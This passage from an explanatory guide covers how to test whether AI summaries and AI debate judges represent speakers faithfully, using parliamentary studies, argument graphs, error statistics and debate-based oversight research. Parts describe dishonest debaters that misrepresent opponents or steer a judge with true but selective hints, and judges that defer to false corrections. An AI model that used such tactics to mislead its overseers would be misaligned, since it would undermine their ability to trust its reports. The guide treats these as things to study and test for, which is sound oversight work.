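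3. **Split the score.** Low precision means that the summary attributes things to the speaker that the speech doesn't support, which is misrepresentation. Low recall means that much of the speech is missing, which is omission.
4. **Average** over all the speakers, or compare groups of speakers.

If a summary reverses John's and Paul's opinions, John's extract says he thinks the proposal is a waste of money, which poorly matches what he said. If the summary leaves Ringo out, his extract is empty. Standard BERTScore software gives an empty text 0 for both precision and recall. Cunningham and colleagues change the precision to 1, because a summary that never mentions Ringo hasn't misrepresented him.

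The speaker-by-speaker scores put the paraphrase only slightly above the two faulty summaries. It scores 0.56, much closer to the 0.50 for the summary with reversed opinions than to the 0.77 for the one that kept the speakers' wording. A tester who set the pass mark at 0.6 would reject a fair report. The method is safer for comparing groups of speakers than for judging a single report, because a bias toward the original wording should affect most speakers similarly.

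The extraction step seems reliable. Cunningham and colleagues had four models extract 147 contributions, and the resulting scores had correlations of 0.74 to 0.86 between every pair of models. Three experts then checked the chosen model's extracts for 30 speakers and rated the extract correct in 96% of their judgments. These checks show that the model can find what a summary says about someone, but not that BERTScore then measures whether that description is fair.

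Similarity scores can't distinguish what a participant stated from what they implied. "Ana said that the closure cost shops customers" and "Ana hinted that the closure cost shops customers" differ by one word, and the extraction step may lose even that word because it targets Ana's position, not how she expressed it. As with entailment checkers, someone still has to check the wording.

### Who gets lost in the European Parliament

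Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006. They chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models each summarised every debate in four ways, using first the official English translation and then the original languages, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

Speaking order had the largest effect. When the models summarised a whole debate in one step, they generally represented speakers in the middle less well than those who opened it. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and often left out the middle of the debate entirely. The effect was much weaker for GPT-5.

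An instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on this pattern in any model, and it seems to have lowered GPT-5's scores. According to the published regression coefficients, GPT-5's predicted score for someone speaking halfway through a debate falls from 0.42 to 0.28 with the instruction. GPT-5 may have mentioned more people and said less about each, but the study didn't test this.

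*Summarising in stages* worked better. The model first summarises each speech under fixed headings: issue, position, argument and proposal, plus a headline and two or three quotations. In the fuller version, it then writes one summary of all the positions, another of all the arguments, and so on, and merges these into the final report. The table shows the regression's predicted scores for speakers at three points in a debate, first for one-step summaries and then for the fuller staged version.

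| Model | Opening speaker | Middle speaker | Closing speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 → 0.26 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.09 |

Staging brings the three groups' scores closer together in every model, but opening speakers do worse with it in GPT-5 and both Claude models. In Gemma 3 the scores become nearly equal because they are all low. A tester should therefore report the average score along with the gap between speakers.

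Staging has its own risks. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's fabrications, and they get better results by reintroducing source passages during merging. In a dispute, the headings could also lead a model to misreport what someone said. If Ana asks, "Is that what we want for the whole town?", a model that has to fill in her "position" may write "opposes extending the closure". The next stage receives only that note, so it cannot recover the fact that she asked a question. Anyone who uses staging should check both the notes and the final report against the answer key.

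It isn't clear how general the effect of speaking order is. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models summarise sets of news articles from left, centre and right outlets, and found no significant effect of article order. This may be because separate articles about one event repeat each other, so a model can skip one without losing much. Length might also explain the difference, since the sets were all under 5,000 words, but it may matter less. The conversations in *DIAL-SUMMER* were shorter still, at 4 to 20 turns, and 29.7% of the 192 summaries failed to mention at least one turn, most often from the middle.

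The language of a speech mattered less than its place in the speaking order. Speeches tended to score lower in languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, a count the researchers used as a rough guide to how much training data a language has. They expected this gap to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it didn't. This may be because the Parliament often translated speeches through a third language and lost some of their meaning.

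The scoring method may also contribute to the lower scores for some languages. Cunningham and colleagues always compared the English extract with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual model that, as they acknowledge, may be weaker in languages such as Maltese or Estonian. To check this, people could write faithful English summaries of speeches in several languages and score them in the same way. If the summaries of Estonian speeches still scored lower, the measure would account for at least part of the difference.

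After adjusting for speaking order, the researchers also found that left-of-centre speakers scored higher in the Claude models' summaries. Phi-4's summaries had a similar gap only when it summarised in stages, because its one-step summaries left out too many speakers for a difference between parties to show. The gap was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries left out more of what speakers from other parties said, rather than that they attributed claims to them that they hadn't made.

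Checking each sentence of such a summary for accuracy would therefore miss most of the problem. The cause is less certain, because the equation for party effects adjusts for when someone spoke but not for the language or length of the speech, and either could differ between parties. A fairer comparison would match speeches on those features, or have a model summarise the same speech twice with different party labels.

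### Mapping the arguments

A summary can mention every speaker and still make a contested proposal look popular. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross, Greene and Antonio Rago describe a way to detect this. They draw the debate as a graph, with the proposals as its roots. Each argument from a speech is a point, with arrows to the proposals or other arguments it supports or attacks. They then draw a second graph from the summary and compare the two.

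Each point has a starting score between 0 and 1. Proposals start at 0.5, and arguments from speeches start at 0.2, a value the researchers chose because it gave reasonable results in early trials. Support then raises a point's strength and attacks lower it, in two steps:

- Two attackers with strengths *a* and *b* have a combined strength of *a* + *b* − *ab*, and further attackers combine in the same way. So do supporters.
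- For a point with starting score *v*, combined attack *A* and combined support *S*, the final strength is *v* − *v*(*A* − *S*) if the attack is at least as strong as the support, and *v* + (1 − *v*)(*S* − *A*) otherwise.

Suppose that two more residents join the Mill Street dispute over whether to extend the closure. Carla says that the street was safer for children, and Dev says that the closure delayed his bus. The graph then has these arrows:

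- Carla's argument supports the proposal.
- Dev's argument attacks it.
- Ana's point about lost customers attacks it too.
- Ben's point that he has seen no evidence about the cause attacks Ana's argument.
- Ben's remark about the traffic count has no arrow, because it favours neither side.

Ben's attack reduces the strength of Ana's argument from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. Ana's and Dev's arguments have a combined strength of 0.16 + 0.2 − 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.328, compared with 0.2 for Carla's support. The proposal's final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.328 − 0.2) = 0.436, which slightly favors opposition.

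Now suppose that a summary leaves out Dev and reports everyone else faithfully. The attack falls to 0.16, so the proposal rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.16) = 0.52. The five properties in the study compare the two graphs as follows:

| Property | Transcript | Summary without Dev | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: share of speech arguments connected to a proposal | 4/5 | 3/4 | Nearly |
| Pro-con ratio: share of connected arguments that favour the proposal | 2/4 | 2/3 | No |
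| Acceptability: whether other arguments answer every attack on the proposal | No, nobody answers Dev | Yes, Ben answers Ana | No |
| Balance: whether strength is above or below 0.5 | Below | Above | No |
| Accuracy: whether strength stays within a chosen margin, here 0.1 | 0.436 | 0.52 | Yes |

Leaving out one speaker changes the balance, even though it changes the strength by less than 0.1. For a debate with many proposals, the last three properties are each scored as the share of proposals on which the summary agrees with the transcript.

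The table counts Ben's doubt as favouring the proposal because it weakens an objection. But Ben never said whether he wanted the closure extended, so a tester shouldn't read the "pro" arguments as a list of supporters. The graph doesn't record who made each argument. If a summary credited Dev's complaint to Carla, every number in the table would still match the transcript. Ana's point about lost customers attacks the proposal only through what she implied, but its arrow would look the same if she had said it outright.

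Relying on only a few of the properties is also risky. In the researchers' own example, one summary scores perfectly on the last three, and they call it much more faithful than the alternative. Yet it leaves out the only argument for one of the proposals, so the share of arguments favouring that proposal drops from a quarter to zero, according to their table.

### How well the summaries kept the balance

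The case study scored summaries of two European Parliament debates by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. BERTScore hardly distinguished them, giving all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84. The graphs showed larger differences:

| Share of proposals preserved | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Strength within 0.1 | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

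All four summaries scored 100% on acceptability, but only because no proposal met the standard in any of the graphs.

The poor balance figures partly reflect how evenly the debates were split. One proposal, which asked the Commission and member states to continue a programme for better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the transcript and 0.54 in Sonnet's summary. That counts as a failure on balance, although the contest was close in both cases. In Haiku's summary the strength was 0.89. Haiku had kept three arguments for the proposal and only one against, while Sonnet had kept six against. Several other contested proposals in that debate also rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 in Haiku's summary.

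Some of that increase may come from how the researchers built the graphs. In the transcript, an argument could support or attack only earlier arguments. In a summary, any sentence could be linked to any other, even in a circle, so sentences could strengthen one another in ways the transcript graph ruled out. Three supporters and one attacker, all at their starting score of 0.2, would raise a proposal's score only to about 0.64, so the rest of the 0.89 must come from other sentences that support those three. Building both graphs under the same rules would show how much of the distortion comes from the summaries themselves.

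The arrows are also uncertain. Claude Haiku drew them by labelling pairs of sentences as support, attack or neither. Haiku 4.5 matched the human labels on 68% of 481 test pairs, and Sonnet 4.5 matched them on 74%. People also found the task hard. Pairs of annotators, all with expertise in EU politics, agreed on 76.6% of the labels overall, but their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic, which is conventionally called fair to moderate.

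The study covers only two debates and its arrows are uncertain, so it is better evidence that summaries can omit opposing arguments than of how often they do. Its graphs are most useful for deciding where to check for omissions. If a proposal's strength rises from 0.5 in the transcript to 0.9 in the summary, a tester can list the attacks on it in the transcript and see which ones the summary dropped.

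### Scoring the Mill Street reports

For a smaller set of debates, a tester can count claims by hand against the answer key. The key for Ana and Ben has three statements and one question, so recall is scored out of four.

Report A conveys all four items in the key and assigns each to the right person, so its recall is 4/4. Its strict precision is also 4/4, because the speakers stated all three claims it attributes to them and it correctly reports the question as a question. Report B conveys none of the four items. Its strict precision is 0/4 and its lenient precision is 2/4.

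Two altered versions of Report A show what each score can catch:

| Report | Strict precision | Lenient precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Report B | 0/4 | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| Report A, with the traffic count credited to Ana | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Report A, with Ben left out | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/4 |

If a report credits Ben's claim to Ana, the error lowers both precision and recall, because Ana didn't make the claim and Ben's claim is missing. Leaving Ben out doesn't lower precision, so a tester who looked only at precision would give an otherwise accurate report full marks.

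Scoring each speaker separately shows whom a report misrepresents. In Report B, lenient precision is 2/2 for Ana and 0/2 for Ben, so all its fabricated claims are about Ben. If a report doesn't mention a speaker, it is best to leave that speaker's precision blank and count the omission separately. Giving absent speakers a precision of 1, as Cunningham and colleagues do, makes sense for separating omission from misrepresentation, but in an overall average it would reward a model for leaving speakers out.

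Some scoring decisions are close. A generous scorer might say that Report B's "the closure harmed shops" conveys that some shops lost customers, which would raise its recall to 1/4. The scorer should decide how to handle such cases before starting and apply the same rules to every report.

Report A gets full marks even though it turns Ana's pointed question into a neutral one. This change doesn't lower recall because the key lists her opposition as implied, so the check for implied content has to catch it.

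A summary of a long debate can't convey every claim, so recall will always be well below 100%. Comparing recall between the sides is more informative. Suppose supporters of a plan make 80 stated claims and opponents make 20, and the report conveys ten from each side. The two sides get equal space, but recall is 12.5% for supporters and 50% for opponents.

The fair way to divide space between the sides depends on what the report is for. A briefing on the arguments might reasonably give both sides equal space, while a record of a meeting should probably stay closer to the proportions in the source. Huang and colleagues measure both standards in their news summaries. They measure equality by the gap between the most and least represented political leanings, and proportionality by how far the summary departs from the proportions in the sources. Strict proportions can leave a small group with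 no space at all, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries of public deliberations already tend to under-represent minority stances. The tester should choose a standard before seeing the results, since a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

### How far to trust an error rate

Suppose a tester checks 200 attributed claims and finds that 10 have no support in the transcript. The error rate is 5%, but another 200 claims from the same model would probably give a slightly different rate. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 2% to 8%.

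That formula works badly when errors are rare or samples are small. If the tester had found no errors, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the model could never make an error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals of this kind are usually much too narrow for small test sets. The Wilson interval, which handles low error rates better, runs from about 3% to 9% here, so a model with a measured error rate of 5% could have a true rate nearly twice as high.

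Both intervals also assume that claims are independent, but errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two speakers early in a debate may get all their later claims wrong too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a *clustered standard error*, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring the total, so errors that occur together count for more. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

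For example, suppose the 200 claims come from 20 debates, with ten claims from each, and all ten errors fall in two of the debates. The calculation goes like this:

1. At a 5% error rate, each debate should have 0.5 errors. The two bad debates have five each, which is 4.5 too many. The other 18 have none, which is 0.5 too few.
2. The sum of the squared differences is 2 × 4.5² + 18 × 0.5² = 45.
3. The standard error is √45 / 200, or about 3.4 percentage points, more than double the earlier figure.

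The 200 claims then provide about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the Wilson interval widens to roughly 1% to 16%. This interval is itself approximate because it rests on only 20 debates. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered standard errors from a table of scored items.

Adding debates usually helps more than checking more claims from the same ones. Averaging results over several summaries of each debate reduces the effect of chance in the model's output, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other debates.

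When comparing two models, the tester should give both the same debates and calculate the difference in error rate for each debate. Some debates are harder to report than others, and taking differences removes much of that variation. If the two models' error rates vary equally across debates and have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated difference has half the variance it would have if the models were tested on separate debates. Matching that precision with separate debates would take about twice as many debates per model.

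## When a model judges a debate between AI systems

To decide a debate between two AI systems, a judge has to work out what each side claimed, just as a reporter would. If the judge gets this wrong, the wrong side may win, and there may be no written report where someone could spot the mistake. Developers may also use the verdicts to train the debaters, so a model that wins by misdescribing its opponent would learn to do it again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how developers might argue that training by debate makes a system safe. One of the conditions it lists is good human input, which a judge who misreads the debaters doesn't provide.

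### The debate protocol

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the simplest version:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
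5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each tries to win.

The judge in this proposal is a person, though Irving and colleagues expected to train models to predict people's verdicts because human time is expensive. Many later experiments use a model weaker than the debaters as the judge.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport would arrive in time, rather than compare every destination.

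The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but they show how it could work in mathematics. In a small version of one of their examples, Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six. Asked how many are in each half, she answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the three. Alice splits that range into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the two. After two more splits, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, which is all the judge has to check. A range a million times as long would need only about 20 more splits.

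Bob can't easily misdescribe Alice's claims in this debate, because they are numbers. In a debate in ordinary language, misreporting can enter at three points:

- **A debater describes the opponent's case**, and may attack a position that the opponent never took.
- **The judge interprets the transcript**, and may take a hint for a statement or credit one side with the other's claim.
- **Someone condenses a long debate before judging**, and the summary may have any of the faults that other summaries have.

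### What it takes to correct a straw man

The debate protocol relies on the debater who was misrepresented to correct a straw man. Suppose two AI systems, Pro and Con, debate whether the council should extend the Mill Street closure. Con says that some shops lost customers during the trial. Pro replies that Con is wrong to think street closures always harm trade. Con can then answer that it said only that some shops lost customers.

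Con can correct a straw man only if it has a turn left. In some experiments, both sides write their statements for each round at the same time, so neither can reply to a straw man made in the final round. Corrections also take up space. One early experiment limited each turn to 750 characters, and Con's correction would use 87 of them. Con may reasonably prefer to make a new argument, but the judge may then take its silence as agreement.

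If Con does object, the judge has to go back to Con's opening statement, find the word "some", conclude that Pro's version was wrong, and then assess what Con claimed. A judge that doesn't check the statement can't tell which side is describing it correctly. Nor can the judge accept every correction, because Con could also object to an accurate description.

Not all experiments account for this kind of misbehaviour. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges with higher general capability did better in debates, even against highly persuasive debaters. But the study assumes that both debaters engage faithfully, which it lists as a limitation.

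### What verified quotes guarantee

Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if debaters can't lie about the evidence they reveal. In their experiment, debaters showed a judge individual pixels from images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Verified quotes serve the same purpose for text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story in each turn, and the software highlighted exact quotes so that the judge knew the words were in the story. Judges picked the right one of two answers in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions of *consultancy*, in which a single adviser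 argues for one answer and is right half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters on similar questions. A tool checked each quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. In debate, human judges were correct 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 78% and 54% in consultancy. The models are now well out of date, but later studies borrow from both designs.

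A verified quote shows that the source contains those words in that order. It can still mislead, for instance if the words come from a character who is lying. In the Mill Street debate, Con could quote Ana's sentence about the lost customers to suggest that the closure was to blame. The quote would pass the check, and Pro would have to point out that Ben had seen no evidence of this.

The quotes in both experiments came from the stories, so checking them didn't verify what debaters said about each other. Extending the check to quotes from an opponent should be easy, because the transcript can already be searched. That would catch invented wording, but not words quoted out of context.

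Michael and colleagues also come closest to measuring misreading directly, because they classified the reasons for wrong verdicts. In 38% of the roughly 24 wrong verdicts in debates between people, or about nine, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 21%, the honest debater failed to respond to the other side. They also mention cases where the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied, but their tally has no category for this.

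In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge ended the debate too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides. The debaters would have had no chance to correct a straw man in the last statements. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations.

They also tried GPT-4 as a debater. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5. Current models probably engage better, but anyone relying on opponents to correct straw men should check that they do.

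### True statements chosen for effect

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can make accurate statements, lead the judge to the right verdict, and still influence the judge's other beliefs. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and can choose evidence that also subtly suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict about safety, but also picks up a view about blame that nobody debated.

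The same thing could happen on Mill Street. Suppose the question is whether any shops lost customers, and Con knows that three shops lost customers after the barriers went up and that the same three lost customers after a supermarket opened. Either statement would win the debate, but the first suggests that the closure was to blame and the second that the supermarket was. Pro has little reason to dispute either hint, because doing so wouldn't help it win. The judge can therefore rely least on the opponent to correct hints about matters outside the question.

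This informal argument is convincing, but the mathematics supports a narrower claim. In the formal model, two systems debate what a computer program would output. One reports a probability for each step of the program, and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. Holland and colleagues consider a debater that shifts every report slightly, by an amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden fact. They prove two main things:

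- If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), the shift barely changes the debater's chance of winning. Here *d* is a number that is larger for programs whose output is more sensitive to small errors.
- Over *T* steps, the transcript reveals information about the hidden fact that grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until there is nothing left to reveal.

So shifts that are each too small to challenge can add up. But *d* is at least 150 in this model, so each shift has to be smaller than 1/2,400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after more than 5.7 million steps. An ordinary debate has a few rounds, and a single sentence can carry a strong hint. The theorem therefore gives little idea of how much a debater could convey in practice.

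The shifted reports are also slightly false, so a separate example in the paper better illustrates true statements chosen for effect. A program has to find any one marked item in a list, and a hidden fact determines which half of the list contains three quarters of the marked items. Every marked item is a correct answer, but its position is a clue to the hidden fact. If each half was equally likely beforehand to contain most of the marked items, one answer from the second half makes it 75% likely that most of them are there.

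In both cases, Holland and colleagues measure how much the transcript reveals about something true. They don't measure whether a judge notices the hint or comes to believe anything false, and they don't test language models. Their paper is still a good reason to examine what a transcript implies as well as what it states.

### Do judges use corrections?

If judges use what the other side tells them, hearing a debate should help them change wrong answers and keep right ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and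 after each debate.

About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

The title overstates the result for models. These are the figures for six of the AI judges when the researchers hadn't instructed them to hold any particular belief:

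| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Most of these models started with far more right answers than the people did, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Gemma's result is still worrying because the model did about as well as guessing, even after one side had argued for the truth.

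In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at what judges did with criticism. A strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored judges using macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to how well they identified right answers and wrong ones.

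Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, compared with having the judge hear only the first model defend its answer. A simpler prompt cut one of those gains to about 7 points. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings. When it helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers about the experiments, reports how often judges checked claims for themselves when they reached the right verdict. In the three successful pairings, they did so at least 91% of the time in debates. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked claims 82% of the time when it heard only one side, but 31% when a critic joined in. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The critics in the unsuccessful pairings were also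 no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, so the study can't show which problem mattered more.

Two examples from the post show the difference. In one, a judge had accepted a program that was supposed to build a tree (a branching network) with a given total size. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least 5, but the program would accept a request for 3. The judge worked through the case and changed its verdict. In the other, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection on the grounds that the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such case. Comparing the judge's explanation with the code would have exposed this misreporting.

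Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, removing all later replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The judges could see the answer under discussion, so they didn't depend on either side's description of it. Later replies may matter more when judges can't see the answer, since a debater would normally use them to correct a straw man. The critic was also free to agree with the answer. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this wasn't really adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed. In another test, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, as judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both sides were wrong.

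The evidence on contested topics is more favourable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims after hearing GPT-4o argue both sides. Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, where they heard only one side, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions, so hearing the other side seems to have protected them. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

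None of these studies counted how often a debater misdescribed its opponent, or compared a judge's account of each side with what that side had said. Khan, Carro, Rahman and their colleagues mainly measured accuracy and confidence. The error categories from Michael and colleagues and the checking rates from Elasky and colleagues show more about how judges handled arguments, but don't measure rates of misreporting. According to *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), most research on debate between language models evaluates the outcome, and less examines the arguments. In *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026), Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues also examine where the method stops working.

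Accuracy is a poor substitute for directly measuring whether a judge understood the debaters, because a judge can pick the right answer after misunderstanding both sides. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) gives an example of what outcome scores can miss. In a debate about whether the Earth is flat, an AI system argued for the same side as the user it was supposed to oppose. Human annotators marked its reply as failing all four of the maxims used for scoring, but six leading models marked it as satisfying all four. This is only one exchange, and the models may have noticed which side the reply supported but scored it on other grounds. Asking them which side it supported would have settled whether they noticed.

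### Checks to add to a debate

One way to catch straw men early is to have *each debater confirm the other's summary* of its case:

1. After the opening statements, each debater summarises the other's position in a few sentences and quotes the words that support each one.
2. The other debater accepts or rejects each sentence. To reject one, it has to quote the words in its own statement that the summary gets wrong or leaves out.
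3. The judge sees the summaries, the objections and the opening statements before the argument continues.

Pro would then have to find words that support "Con says street closures always harm trade", but would not be able to. Con could object to that claim before Pro built an argument on it.

No study described here tests this procedure, and the support for it is indirect. Judges sometimes stop after one round, and the critic's first message can largely decide the verdict, so a late correction may not affect it. As with people shown an account of their own view, a debater's approval doesn't prove that the summary is fair, especially when the debater is arguing to win. Disputed sentences therefore need checking against the transcript.

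*Cross-examination* can help when the original words are ambiguous. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, and the judge sees the answers. Pro could ask the earlier Con whether it meant that the closure caused the loss. That copy hasn't seen Pro's later attack, so it can't adjust its answer to avoid the attack. But the answer still comes from a system trained to win, and a clarification shouldn't replace what Con originally said.

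The judge should also be checked. Before giving a verdict, it should write down what each side claimed and quote the words it relied on, so that a tester can compare this account with an answer key made from the debate. The judge that invented a special case for zero would have had no line to quote. The checking rates from Elasky and colleagues also support this step, since judges that tested the critic's claims benefited from debate. But it isn't known whether requiring quotations would make a weaker judge start checking.

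A tester can find out whether a judge uses corrections by varying the correction and keeping the opening statement the same. In all four versions below, Con begins by saying that some shops on Mill Street lost customers during the trial closure.

| Version | How Pro describes Con's claim | How Con replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fair description | Some shops lost customers. | Makes a new argument. |
| Uncorrected straw man | Street closures always harm trade. | Makes a new argument. |
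| Corrected straw man | Street closures always harm trade. | "I said only that some shops lost customers." |
| Unfounded complaint | Some shops lost customers. | "I never said that any shop lost customers." |

The correct account of Con's opening claim is the same in every version. A judge that relies on Pro's description will get the second version wrong. A judge that believes whoever spoke last will get the third right but the fourth wrong. The unfounded complaint matters because Michael and colleagues saw judges wrongly conclude that an honest debater had lied.

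Suppose a tester runs 100 debates in each version. The judge describes Con's claim correctly in 60 debates with an uncorrected straw man and 85 with a corrected one, so the correction helped in a net 25 debates. If the judge is right in 95 debates with a fair description but only 50 with an unfounded complaint, it is probably deferring to complaints instead of checking them. The tester should also record the verdicts, to see whether a straw man changes who wins even when the judge describes both positions correctly.

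For a long debate, the tester should have the model judge the full transcript and the condensed version separately, then compare its accounts of the debate as well as its verdicts. The experiments above give little guidance on condensing because their debates were short enough to read in full. Khan and colleagues, for example, limited transcripts to 900 words. Studies of parliamentary summaries suggest that the middle of a debate is most at risk, which is where many corrections will be. Whoever condenses the debate should keep each correction next to the attack it answers. Cutting everything after the first criticism worked for code and puzzles, but in other debates it could keep a straw man and delete the reply.

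*Hints that favour the same conclusion* also need a check across the whole debate. Holland and colleagues propose letting a debater challenge an opponent's lean that persists over many steps, even if no single step is far enough off to challenge. In their model, an unbiased debater wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. A tester could similarly list the implied claims in each side's statements and check whether they all suggest, say, that the council is at fault. The evidence for their proposal is purely mathematical, and real debates have no exact probabilities to compare.

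*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes debates between an honest and a dishonest debater. According to its title, partial checking can make oversight worse. One plausible reason is that a judge who sees a few of a debater's statements pass may trust everything else that debater says. It is therefore worth running the same debates with and without each check to see whether it helps.

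If several models judge the same debate, they should write their accounts and verdicts separately. Carro and colleagues gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and had them discuss a debate until they agreed. Their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. When copies of the same model discussed a debate without having to agree, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. A judge that correctly notices a straw man could be talked out of that finding in the same way.

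## When a model summarises or mediates between people

Ana and Ben might want two documents from a model: a report of their argument for residents who missed it, and a joint statement that both could sign and send to the council. The report may contain only what they said or conveyed. The statement can include ideas that neither of them had, because they decide afterwards whether to accept it.

Suppose the model drafts this proposal: "We want the council to restart the traffic count and survey the shops before it decides whether to extend the closure." Ben said that the count had stopped, but he didn't ask anyone to restart it, and nobody mentioned a survey. A proposal can add such requests, but the council's minutes would misreport the dispute if they recorded that "Ana and Ben called for a survey of the shops". If both residents sign the proposal, the minutes could accurately record that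 they endorsed an AI-drafted statement calling for a survey.

Even then, signing a statement commits a person to less than asserting what is in it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, trace the term "common ground" to linguistics, where it covers claims people accept for the purpose of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Ana could accept the survey as a compromise and still think the council should reopen the street tomorrow.

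### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who emphasised the role of communication in reaching agreement. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works with small groups of up to five people, and one question takes about 15 minutes:

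1. **Opinions.** Each person writes a short paragraph answering a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
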